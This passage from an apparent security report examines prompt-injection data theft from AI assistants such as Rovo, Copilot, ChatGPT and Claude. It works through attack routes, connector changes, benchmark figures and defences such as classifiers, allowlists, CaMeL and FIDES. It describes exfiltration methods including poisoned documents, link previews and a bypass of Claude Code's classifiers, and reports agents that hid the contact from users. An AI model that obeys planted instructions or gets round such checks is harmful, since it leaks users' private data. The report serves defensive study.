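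The original Bugcrowd report, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by a researcher with the username loacker, includes the date of the fix and the bounty, which Varonis' post omits. Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, about two months after Varonis had sent Reprompt to Microsoft. It accepted the report and paid $6,000 on 6 January 2026, then fixed the flaw on 8 July, six months after the payment and 246 days after the report. The researcher confirmed that the fix worked, and the record became public in July, some weeks before Varonis published its account on 7 August.

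The example prompt in the bug report asked Rovo to help identify a picture whose address included the stolen data. It also told Rovo to make every request twice, the trick that had defeated Copilot's check on outgoing addresses. Varonis later wrote that Rovo could be attacked without this trick and that its safeguards against untrusted prompts were "almost non-existent".

According to loacker, after the fix the crafted links no longer insert and run an attacker's instructions, which removes one source of injected instructions. Neither account mentions a new limit on the addresses Rovo could open.

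### A poisoned document and a switch that missed a tool

PromptArmor reported its attack to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, while RovoBlast was still open. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide to managing a backlog (a list of outstanding work) and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to the attacker's web address and open the resulting address. Rovo does not ask for approval. If she reopens the chat, she sees suggested changes to her tickets but no trace of the request to the attacker's address.

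PromptArmor calls this attack zero-click because nobody has to approve the transfer. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file. The same disagreement over the label arose with AgentFlayer and ZombieAgent.

The underlying fault was that Rovo's tool for opening web pages accepted addresses that Rovo had just composed. Rovo had no rule against this, although OpenAI had banned it in ChatGPT in 2025. Researchers had since published ways around OpenAI's ban.

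Atlassian let administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the attack worked even with web search off. The setting removed Rovo's ability to search but left the separate tool that opens search results available. An administrator who had turned off web search could reasonably have believed that Rovo could not access the web. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode had a similar gap when OpenAI left the HTML preview off its list of restricted features.

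PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from URLs in its answers. PromptArmor did not build a full attack on Rovo using these images, but they are the same route for leaking data that Rehberger reported to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and sent a case number two days after the report. According to The Hacker News, PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, 74 days after its report. The attack still worked then, four weeks after the RovoBlast fix. Neither flaw had a CVE as of 8 August, and neither disclosure reports that anyone had used the attacks against a real organisation.

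### The present state of the document attack

Atlassian's undated help page *Manage web access for Rovo* lists one switch for opening public web pages and another for searching the web. An administrator cannot turn on search without also turning on page access. The page-access switch appears to cover the ability that the web-search setting did not, but Atlassian does not say when it added this switch or whether the switch stops PromptArmor's attack.

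Even if it does, both switches are on by default, so a customer who has never opened the settings page gets no benefit from them. Turning off page access also stops Rovo from reading any public page, a much greater restriction than a check on composed addresses. Atlassian also warns that turning off web access may not block connected tools.

An administrator can test this without planting any text. She turns web access off and asks Rovo to open a page on the company's own server, with a made-up word added to the address. If the word appears in the server's log, the tool still works. The same test with web access on shows whether Atlassian has started to check addresses that Rovo composes. A refusal from Rovo would be weak evidence, because the model might refuse one request and accept the next.

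Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was working with customers on "protective controls" and investing in further solutions. It compared the attacks to phishing, said they affect AI systems across the industry, and advised customers to verify that any content they give its apps comes from a trusted source. This advice is sensible for a file found online, but less useful against RovoBlast, whose link led to Atlassian's own website. It cannot work for support tickets, which PromptArmor lists among the other places an attacker could plant the text, because companies accept tickets from people they don't know.

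Customers can limit the damage an attack could do by restricting access to Rovo, which is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Varonis complains that companies cannot fully uninstall it, but according to The Hacker News, administrators can block it for individual apps, and Enterprise customers can also control it by user group. If a site runs several products from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available unless Rovo is disabled in all of them.

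Rovo's permission checks help only partly. In *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, Atlassian's chief information security officer, David Cross, assures customers that Rovo always respects the user's permissions. Both attacks worked within those permissions, since Rovo read only what the victim could open. The checks keep an attacker from reaching the whole company's data through one employee. This helps a good deal if the employee has narrow access, but very little if the employee has broad access to sensitive data, as the head of finance would.

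### Counting the routes

The RovoBlast repair closed one source, and PromptArmor's attack used another. How much protection a repair like this gives depends on how many sources and sinks the assistant has and whether each source can reach each sink.

In ChatGPT, at least, they can. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* explains that the agent's connectors share one trust boundary, so the agent can take data from one service and send it to another. Text planted anywhere may therefore lead to a leak anywhere else. If outsiders can write to $r$ sources and the assistant has $s$ sinks, a tester has

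$$r \times s$$

routes to check. Suppose the building firm's assistant reads 12 sources that outsiders can write to, such as incoming mail, invitations and shared files, and has 5 sinks. That makes 60 routes.

The firm then connects a customer-support service, where anyone can open a ticket and the assistant can post replies. The new connector is both a source and a sink, so the total rises to $13 \times 6 = 78$. In general, a connector of this kind adds

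$$(r+1)(s+1) - rs = r + s + 1$$

routes, here 18. Someone who tests only the new service, by checking whether a planted ticket can leak data into a reply, covers one of them. The other 17 include a ticket that makes the assistant open a web page, and an email that makes it post the bid price in a ticket.

According to Cross, customers can connect more than 50 services to Rovo. If 50 of them were both sources and sinks, there would be 2,500 routes from source to sink. That is an upper limit for 50 services, since many connectors probably only read and few companies would connect everything. But Atlassian doesn't choose which services a customer combines, and 50 connectors can form 1,225 pairs.

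Testing each route also takes many attempts, for the same reason that retesting a fix does. Twenty attempts on each of the firm's 78 routes would mean 1,560 runs, and a new model version would be a reason to repeat them all.

A read-only connector from an unknown developer is both a source and a sink, though its role as a sink is easy to miss. Rehberger warns that third-party connectors receive data in the course of the agent's research. OpenAI tried to limit the danger from custom connectors by requiring them to offer only search and fetch, but the search terms still go to whoever runs the service.

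By the same formula, closing one sink in the firm's original set-up removes 12 routes, while closing one source removes 5. If Atlassian had stopped every Rovo tool from opening addresses that Rovo had composed, neither RovoBlast nor PromptArmor's attack would have worked as published.

A deterministic limit on a sink is also easier to test. It applies no matter where the planted text came from, so the firm needs only one test per sink, or 5 tests instead of 60. Defences that rely on the model's judgement still need all 60, because a model that ignores an instruction in an email may follow the same instruction in a ticket.

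### Connectors that change after approval

All of this assumes that a connector doesn't change after the company approves it. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors available for ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them, or 37 per cent, changed in that period.

PromptArmor counted many kinds of change, most of which do not involve permissions. Its study therefore does not support a headline about it on the Russian news site SecurityLab, which said that a third of connectors changed the rights users had granted them.

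| Change | Number |
|---|---:|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the endpoints they communicate over | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete content | 21 |
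| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |
| Connectors that gained new ways to present output | 8 |

A permission scope is one item on the list that a user approves when connecting an account. If each of the 86 new scopes had belonged to a different connector, 3.4 per cent of the connectors in the sample would have gained permissions. The real share is probably lower, because PromptArmor's examples show Slack gaining 33 scopes, Brex 16 and Dropbox 8. If those 57 are among the 86, at most 32 connectors gained any, or about 1.3 per cent of the sample.

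PromptArmor describes its sample of 2,517 connectors as already live, but the two catalogues together listed only 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. The sample therefore seems to include connectors added during the study and perhaps some that disappeared. Connectors added in late June had little time to change, so the share that changed among those present throughout could be higher than 37 per cent.

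The nine minutes in the title refer to changes across both catalogues combined. At that rate, a company with twelve typical connectors would see a change about every 31 hours. If it had picked its twelve at random, the chance that none of them changed in six weeks would be about 0.4 per cent. But the changes were very uneven. Datadog's connector alone changed 310 times, while nearly two-thirds of the sample didn't change at all.

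For data theft, the important rows are those in which a connector gains a way to write. If one of the building firm's 12 sources gains a write action, the firm goes from 5 sinks to 6 and from 60 routes to 72 without connecting anything new. Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only gained a write action. Others could already write and became able to do much more. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number of its tools that could write rose from 3 to 10. Google Drive's connector gained tools for sharing files. Sharing a file with an outsider reveals its contents even though the file never leaves Google, much as the event in Miggo's attack never left Google Calendar.

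The model reads a tool's description to decide when to use the tool, so a rewritten description can change the assistant's behaviour while its permissions stay the same. Most rewrites are presumably harmless, but a company's test of a connector in May is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave with it in July.

ChatGPT also added a field that lets a connector's developer put instructions directly in the model's context. No connectors used it in early May, and 283 did by the end of June. Most developers use the field to explain how their connector works best. The developer of one connector, Aleph, used it to instruct the assistant to submit feedback whenever a tool returns a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with. No attacker is involved, since the developer supplied both the destination for the data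 and the instruction to send it there.

PromptArmor says that these changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. OAuth, the usual sign-in standard, normally requires users to approve wider permissions for a connector, but not a new tool that works within the existing permissions. Users are therefore most likely to notice a change that widens permissions, which is one of the rarest kinds.

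PromptArmor sells software that monitors connectors, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming. But a single firm with twelve connectors would get, on average, about eight of the 1,686 new tools in six weeks, few enough for an administrator to review. OpenAI and Anthropic could make this review standard by withholding each new tool until the customer approves it.

### Link previews and private channels

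With many connectors, the request that leaks the data may come from a company that never agreed to protect it. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the messaging service usually opens the page itself to show a title and a picture under the message. Suppose planted text makes the building firm's assistant post a message containing the attacker's web address with the bid price added to the end. The messaging service requests that address for the preview, and the price appears in the attacker's log without anyone clicking the link.

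OpenAI ranks write actions by who can see the result, which makes a message in a private channel, visible only to trusted colleagues, a medium risk. This test otherwise works well, but previews undermine it because they let the attacker receive the price without being able to read the channel.

Checking the addresses the assistant opens would miss this, because the assistant doesn't open one. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's background processing had the same effect when it followed a link in a saved file, but Microsoft ran both the assistant and the file storage, so it could fix every step. For Slack or Telegram, at least three parties could act. The assistant's maker could check every address in the text it passes to a connector. The connector's developer could turn off previews, which both services allow for messages posted by software. The messaging service could stop previewing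 such links by default. Because previews are an ordinary feature that people like, each of the three can reasonably regard the problem as someone else's.

### Attacks in which every part works

A support ticket can be both the source of an injection and the sink for the stolen data. Willison (2025) summarises an attack that the security company Cato demonstrated on Atlassian's MCP server, which lets AI assistants work with Jira and Confluence. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions. When an employee asks an assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's access and writes internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The attack relies on accepting tickets, reading them and posting replies, which are all normal functions of a support desk.

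The security company Invariant Labs had described the same pattern in May 2025 with GitHub's MCP server. The attacker posted an issue, or public bug report, in the victim's public code repository. When the victim asked an assistant to review the open issues, the assistant read the planted text, collected information from the victim's private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see it. Correcting a line of the server's code would not have prevented this, because the requests were valid and came from an authorised user's assistant, and the server could not detect that a stranger had prompted them.

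Limiting which repositories the assistant can use together does help. If it may open only one repository in a session, it cannot copy text from a private repository into a public one. GitHub can offer narrow permissions and the assistant's maker can enforce the limit, but the user usually decides which repositories to connect and may not know that the choice matters. Anthropic similarly called the user's configuration the security boundary for Desktop Extensions. That argument is weakest when, as here, the user has connected a single well-known service and installed nothing unusual.

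Some connectors involve companies that the user has never heard of. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined the 7,517 tools in 487 Claude connectors and judged that 189 connectors probably pass requests to a second AI service. For example, a search of Zoom meetings may send the query to any of twelve companies that process data for Zoom. SecurityLab notes Anthropic's warning that connected services handle information on their own systems and under their own rules.

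PromptArmor is concerned here with where the data goes, but a second model also complicates the defence against planted text. Box's connector includes tools that let Box's AI read a document and answer questions about it. Claude receives only the answer, even if text in the document has misled Box's model. A classifier that screens Claude's input therefore cannot check the document itself, and Anthropic does not control how well Box's model resists planted text.

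Each service a user connects also increases the damage an ordinary security flaw can do. In July 2026, Zenity published AgentForger, in which a conventional web flaw gave an outsider an agent with the victim's connectors. Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions does not fix such a flaw.

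## Tests of defences that do not depend on blocking one exit

A firm whose assistant has 60 or more routes from source to sink would gain most from a defence that works on all of them at once. Developers have tried three approaches: training the model to ignore planted instructions, adding classifiers that inspect inputs and outputs, and dividing the assistant so that text from outsiders cannot determine its actions. Training and classifiers had improved a great deal by 2026, but both are still probabilistic. Dividing the assistant can guarantee that certain attacks fail, but it also prevents the assistant from doing some of the tasks people want it for.

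### Four tests of one model

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, gives prompt-injection results by attacker and number of attempts. The figures here are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Success against the model alone | Success with added classifiers |
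|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | Competition participants, against earlier models | 15 | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Coding | Automated, trained on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Automated, trained on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
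| Web browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The replayed attacks come from a benchmark that the testing company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, in 28 scenarios that end in harm such as stolen data or an unwanted payment. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Replayed attacks cannot adapt to the model being tested. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns by trial and error, but for the coding test it had been trained only against older models.

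Anthropic's models improved quickly. The previous Opus model had failed in 31.5 per cent of attempts in the browser test. But a model's resistance in one setting is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, failed 29.7 per cent of the time in the browser, compared with 0.93 per cent for the smaller Sonnet 5, yet it did better than Sonnet 5 at computer use. These results give mixed support to OpenAI's expectation that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee.

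The training did not obviously make the model less capable, since Opus 5 beat its predecessor across Anthropic's capability tests. But those tests might not show whether the model had started to ignore a client's emailed requests even when the user wanted it to act on them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack through self-play, so that OpenAI can find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to tell them apart. Riley Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent resistance to direct injection and 97.13 per cent to indirect injection. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's without knowing who attacked and how many attempts they were allowed.

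Gray Swan has since begun publishing comparisons that don't rely on the developers, and it pays for these public tests itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can run on their own machines, failed 94.3 per cent of the time. A company that builds an assistant on an open model may therefore start with much less protection than a user of Gemini or Claude has.

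PromptArmor says the attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, succeeded against leading models from every provider. It also calls *FrontierBreach* the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5 per cent attack success rate against that model means this claim was either wrong or is now out of date.

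### What a one per cent success rate means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1 per cent of the time in an earlier Anthropic test, and describes this as a meaningful risk. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

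With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, the attacker's chance of getting through is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that in one scenario out of ten the attack works 10 per cent of the time, and in the other nine it never works. The average is still 1 per cent. After 100 attempts in each, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario and none of the rest, so the share of scenarios broken is 10 per cent, not 63. In general, if scenario $i$ of $n$ has its own rate $p_i$ and $\bar p$ is their average,

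$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

Published results fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against an older model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent). If those successes had fallen at random across the 14 scenarios, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine. All of them were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 per cent of the time.

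VentureBeat reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier computer-use test. The attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If they do count scenarios, the attacker failed in three of them after 200 attempts without safeguards, though it succeeded easily in others.

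An average rate is a poor guide to the building firm's own risk, because its mix of connectors and habits may match one of the resistant scenarios or the weak one. Sending the same email to 100 employees is also very different from making 100 independent attempts, because wording that fails on one employee will probably fail on most.

Attempts can also depend on each other in the attacker's favour, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance next time. Radware, for example, rewrote the ShadowLeak email until the attack became reliable. Anthropic describes its tests as generous to the attacker, since a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. But an attacker can buy the same assistant, practise on his own mailbox and send the victim only the version that worked, although the victim's files and settings may differ.

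### Classifiers against an attacker who adapts

Anthropic's classifiers for incoming text, which it calls "probes", inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, they cut the attack success rate against the older Opus 4.8 from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent. In the computer-use test, they cut it only from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate with these results, so the effect on users is unknown. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine emails, someone who receives a hundred a day would have about one hidden each day.

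*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero. The researchers used a program that repeatedly proposed a wording, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to improve the next one. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Four of the twelve were filters that classify text as malicious or harmless, and the attacks got past each of them in most cases. Spotlighting, the marking technique that Microsoft uses in Copilot, failed more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced.

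These attackers could make far more attempts than an outsider emailing a stranger, and they sometimes knew far more about the system. The paper's results therefore don't predict how often a filter fails in daily use, but they cast doubt on the near-zero attack success rates originally reported, which came mostly from replaying attacks the defences had been built to stop.

A test of a current product had the same problem in August 2026. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that replaces approval prompts with automatic checks: the probes on incoming text and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Rehberger then wrote his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent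 of a small number of runs.

Rehberger summed up his method as "An attack does not tell the model what to do," and his web page contained no order for Claude to do anything harmful. When Claude's usual way of fetching the page failed, it tried another, received a folder of files and refused to run the program inside. It wrote its own script instead, but ran it in that folder, where the script loaded one of the attacker's files in place of a standard component.

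Zero successes in 720 independent runs would normally put the true rate below about 0.4 per cent. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and Rehberger used a different kind. His result also weakens Anthropic's argument that an attack must defeat the two classifiers independently. The incoming text contained no planted command to detect, and the outgoing action was a script that Claude had written for an innocent purpose, so a single trick could get past both.

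The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, needs the same caution. It rests on the 129 browser scenarios in which auto mode stopped every attack. That is a strong result, and auto mode also stopped every attack on Mythos 5, which was easy to mislead without it. But an earlier perfect result was not repeated with a newer model. In February 2026, Anthropic's automated attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. In July's coding test, the newer Opus 4.8 failed in 7 per cent of attempts with extended thinking and 17 per cent without. The difference is more likely due to a stronger attacker or harder scenarios than to a worse model.

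OpenAI objects to classifiers on the grounds that spotting a good injection is as hard as spotting a lie. This objection does not depend on these numbers. Rehberger's attack did not even contain a false statement to detect.

### Warnings in the prompt and limits on the network

*Silent Egress*, a study by four researchers at eBay, compared defences aimed at the model with defences that restrict its requests. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model that runs on a single computer, put a made-up secret in its context, and asked it to summarise web pages containing planted instructions. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88 per cent of 480 runs. In 95 per cent of those cases, its answer to the user gave no sign of the contact. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

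The researchers then tried each defence 30 times against one of the most reliable attacks.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---:|
| None | 100% |
| Marking web text as untrusted data | 100% |
| A standing order to ignore instructions in web text | 67% |
| Both | 57% |
| An allowlist of four domains | 0% |
| A block on suspicious addresses | 0% |

The last two defences in the prompt differ by only three runs, which may be chance. The difference between the prompt defences and the network defence is much too large to be chance. With the allowlist on, the model tried to send the secret in every run, and ordinary software blocked every attempt.

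The perfect scores are partly due to an easy test. The attacker's domain was evil-collector.net, which no company would put on its allowlist, and the address filter looked for "collect", among other words. Attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude used Azure, Teams, Bing and Anthropic's own API, all of which were permitted. The researchers acknowledge that redirects and compromised sites can defeat an allowlist.

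The researchers also report perfect scores for two filters that looked for secrets in outgoing addresses, but the scores are hard to interpret because the model made no requests in the runs with one filter and few in the runs with the other. Neither filter should have affected what the model tried to do. They suggest that the model avoided random-looking text because it was being monitored, but they don't explain how it could have known.

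In half of the 480 runs, the planted text told the model to split the secret into four pieces and send each in its own request. The small model handled these longer instructions badly, and at least one request reached the attacker in about 77 per cent of these runs, compared with 99 per cent when it sent the secret whole. The results do not include the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, which would matter more to the attacker. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes with the pieces, though it might also refuse the instructions.

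The absolute rates are a poor guide to how commercial assistants would perform, since those have had far more training against prompt injection than a small model with a minimal prompt. The ranking of the defences is more likely to carry over, because a network rule does not depend on the model's judgement. As a fuller solution, the researchers propose taint tracking, a technique from conventional security. The software marks everything from the web as tainted, does the same for anything derived from it, and checks for the mark before a sensitive action.

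### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the mail

In March 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes CaMeL, a design for an assistant based on that idea. CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal to give one model access to tools and have a second model, without tools, read untrusted text. Suppose the building firm's employee asks her assistant to find the deadline in today's note about the tender and send it to her colleague Priya.

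1. A privileged model receives her request and a list of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program: find the note, extract a date from it, look up Priya's address, send her the date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores each result in a variable, and the privileged model does not see the contents.
3. To extract the date, the program passes the note to a quarantined model. This model can read the stranger's text but has no tools, and it must return a value of the type requested, in this case a date.
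4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The date carries the label of the stranger's note, and anything computed from the date inherits that label.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the developer has written. If an action would break a rule, it stops or asks the user.

The stranger's note can include an instruction for the assistant to also open a web address with the bid price in it. Even if this misleads the quarantined model, that model cannot open anything. The program has no step that opens the address, because the plan was complete before any model had read the note.

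A fixed plan alone would not be enough. If the employee asked the assistant to send the firm's bid to the address given in the note, the stranger would supply the recipient without changing the plan. The labels mark the recipient as coming from an untrusted email and the bid as being for internal readers, so the interpreter would block the message or require her approval before sending it.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat services, and 629 test cases that combine a task with a planted attack. With its guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, about a twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent completed by the same kind of assistant without a defence. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

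CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions that pass through its interpreter. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong date. If the chat window automatically loads images from an answer, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak, the image request needs its own label check. Data can also leak through the number or timing of permitted actions. If a program opens a harmless page once for every unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are unpaid.

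The design would have stopped Miggo's calendar attack, because a plan for checking whether the employee is free on Tuesday reads the calendar and writes nothing. No check on web addresses could have stopped that attack. The design would help much less with parameter-to-prompt flaws such as Reprompt, where the attacker's words arrive as the user's request. The privileged model would then include the theft in its plan, and only the rules on who may receive private data could prevent it.

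Someone has to write those rules for each tool that can send or share data. A firm with 6 of these sinks needs rules for 6 tools, not for all 78 of its routes. But connectors often gain new tools, as PromptArmor found, and the guarantee would not cover a new sink until someone wrote a rule for it.

### FIDES: planning as it goes

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers described in May 2025 in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also labels data, but its model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary assistant, and does not need a complete plan at the start. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it.

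The labels also apply to the model's own context. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the software treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and the rules forbid consequential actions such as sending a message. An assistant that regularly reads mail would soon be unable to take any such action, so FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The model can pass a hidden email from one tool to another without reading it, or have a separate, isolated model answer a question about it. It reads the text itself only when the task can't be done any other way, and after that it can no longer take those actions.

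This is close to the rule on dropping privileges that David C relays. Hidden variables make the rule less restrictive, because the assistant keeps its privileges until it reads the text. FIDES can also change its plan after reading something trusted, such as the firm's own handbook, which an assistant with a fixed program cannot easily do. The researchers report that its rules stopped the planted attacks in AgentDojo while leaving a broad range of tasks possible. PYMNTS describes FIDES as deterministic, in contrast to the Spotlighting and Prompt Shields that Microsoft uses in its products.

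### An answer to the SQL comparison

David C wrote in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre that a language model has no internal boundary between commands and data. CaMeL's design is compatible with this point because it puts the boundary outside the model. The program is like the fixed command in a parameterised database query, and the stranger's email is like the input, which the interpreter never runs.

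The parallel holds for the choice of actions but not for their content. A database stores a hostile string without interpreting it, whereas the quarantined model has to interpret the stranger's email to find the date, and the email can mislead it. The separation therefore prevents an outsider from adding a step to the plan, but it cannot ensure that every value in the plan is true. David C's claim is about what happens inside a model, and he himself recommended deterministic safeguards around it. CaMeL and FIDES are detailed examples of such safeguards, so their claims about what the surrounding software allows conflict with his less than they appear to.

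### Tasks that need the outsider's instructions

The FIDES paper sorts tasks by how much they depend on untrusted text. Some tasks, such as forwarding today's mail to a colleague, can be done without interpreting the text. In others, the request makes the steps clear, but a model has to extract something from the text, such as a tender deadline. Both designs can handle these two kinds of task, but they have trouble when the text determines which steps to take.

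For some tasks, an employee wants an outsider's words to direct the assistant, which is what a parameterised query is designed to prevent. Examples include doing what a client asks in an email, working through a queue of support tickets, and researching a supplier by following whichever links look useful. The assistant can ask the employee to approve each action, but frequent approval prompts soon lose their value. It can also be limited to a few actions, so that a ticket can trigger only a reply or a refund below a fixed amount, for example. That works for routine business but fails for unusual requests, which are often the ones people most want to delegate.

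Computer use is harder still, because the assistant normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a paper of January 2026, tested a defence in which a trusted model wrote a full plan before the assistant saw the screen, with branches for what might appear there. This kept planted instructions from adding steps. An attacker could still alter the screen so that the assistant took a branch that was in the plan but wrong for the situation. The assistant retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

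There is little evidence from everyday products. Google's central policy engine for Gemini, described in April 2026, can restrict the order in which tools run. This is a coarser control than labelling each value. An office where most requests resemble "summarise this and send it to Priya" might lose less usefulness than CaMeL did in AgentDojo, while an office that wants an agent to clear its ticket queue would lose much more.

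## How the vendors handled the reports

The vendors fixed most of the flaws that researchers reported, in about one to ten months. The last column of the table shows whether someone later published a different way to get the same kind of result from the same product. A "yes" does not prove that the fix failed, because the vendor had sometimes already received the report of the other method when it made the fix.

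| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | What the fix blocked | CVE | Another route published later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer (ChatGPT) | Not given | By 6 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | Probably images from Azure storage | None named | Yes, ShadowLeak |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | Sept 2025 | Addresses that ChatGPT had altered | None named | Yes, ZombieAgent |
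| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 Sept 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026 | Most links found in emails | None named | Yes, DNS look-ups |
| Lockdown Mode pop-up (ChatGPT) | Not given | By 18 Sept 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | Pop-ups from the HTML preview | None named | None found |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Unclear | CVE-2025-32711 | Yes, SearchLeak and ReLeak |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | 31 Aug 2025 | 13 Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Unclear | None named | Yes, CoSnitch |
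| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Not given | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Unclear | CVE-2026-42824 | Yes, ReLeak |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Dec 2025 | 18 Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | Unclear | CVE-2026-24301 | None found |
| ReLeak, three routes (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | 29 July to 20 Aug 2026 | 17 Sept, 11 Nov and 15 Nov 2026 | Dec 2026 | Unclear | None named | None found |
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Gemini) | 22 Feb 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | Aug 2025 | Some risky actions without approval, suspicious links | None named | Yes, Miggo's calendar event |
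| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | June 2025 | By Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | Unclear | None named | None found |
| Miggo's calendar event (Gemini) | Not given | By Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Unclear | None named | None found |
| Upload to another account (claude.ai) | 25 Oct 2025 | No confirmed fix | Oct 2025 | – | None named | Oasis used the same route |
| Upload to another account (Claude Cowork) | Not given | By May 2026 | Jan 2026 | Requests with another account's key | None named | None found |
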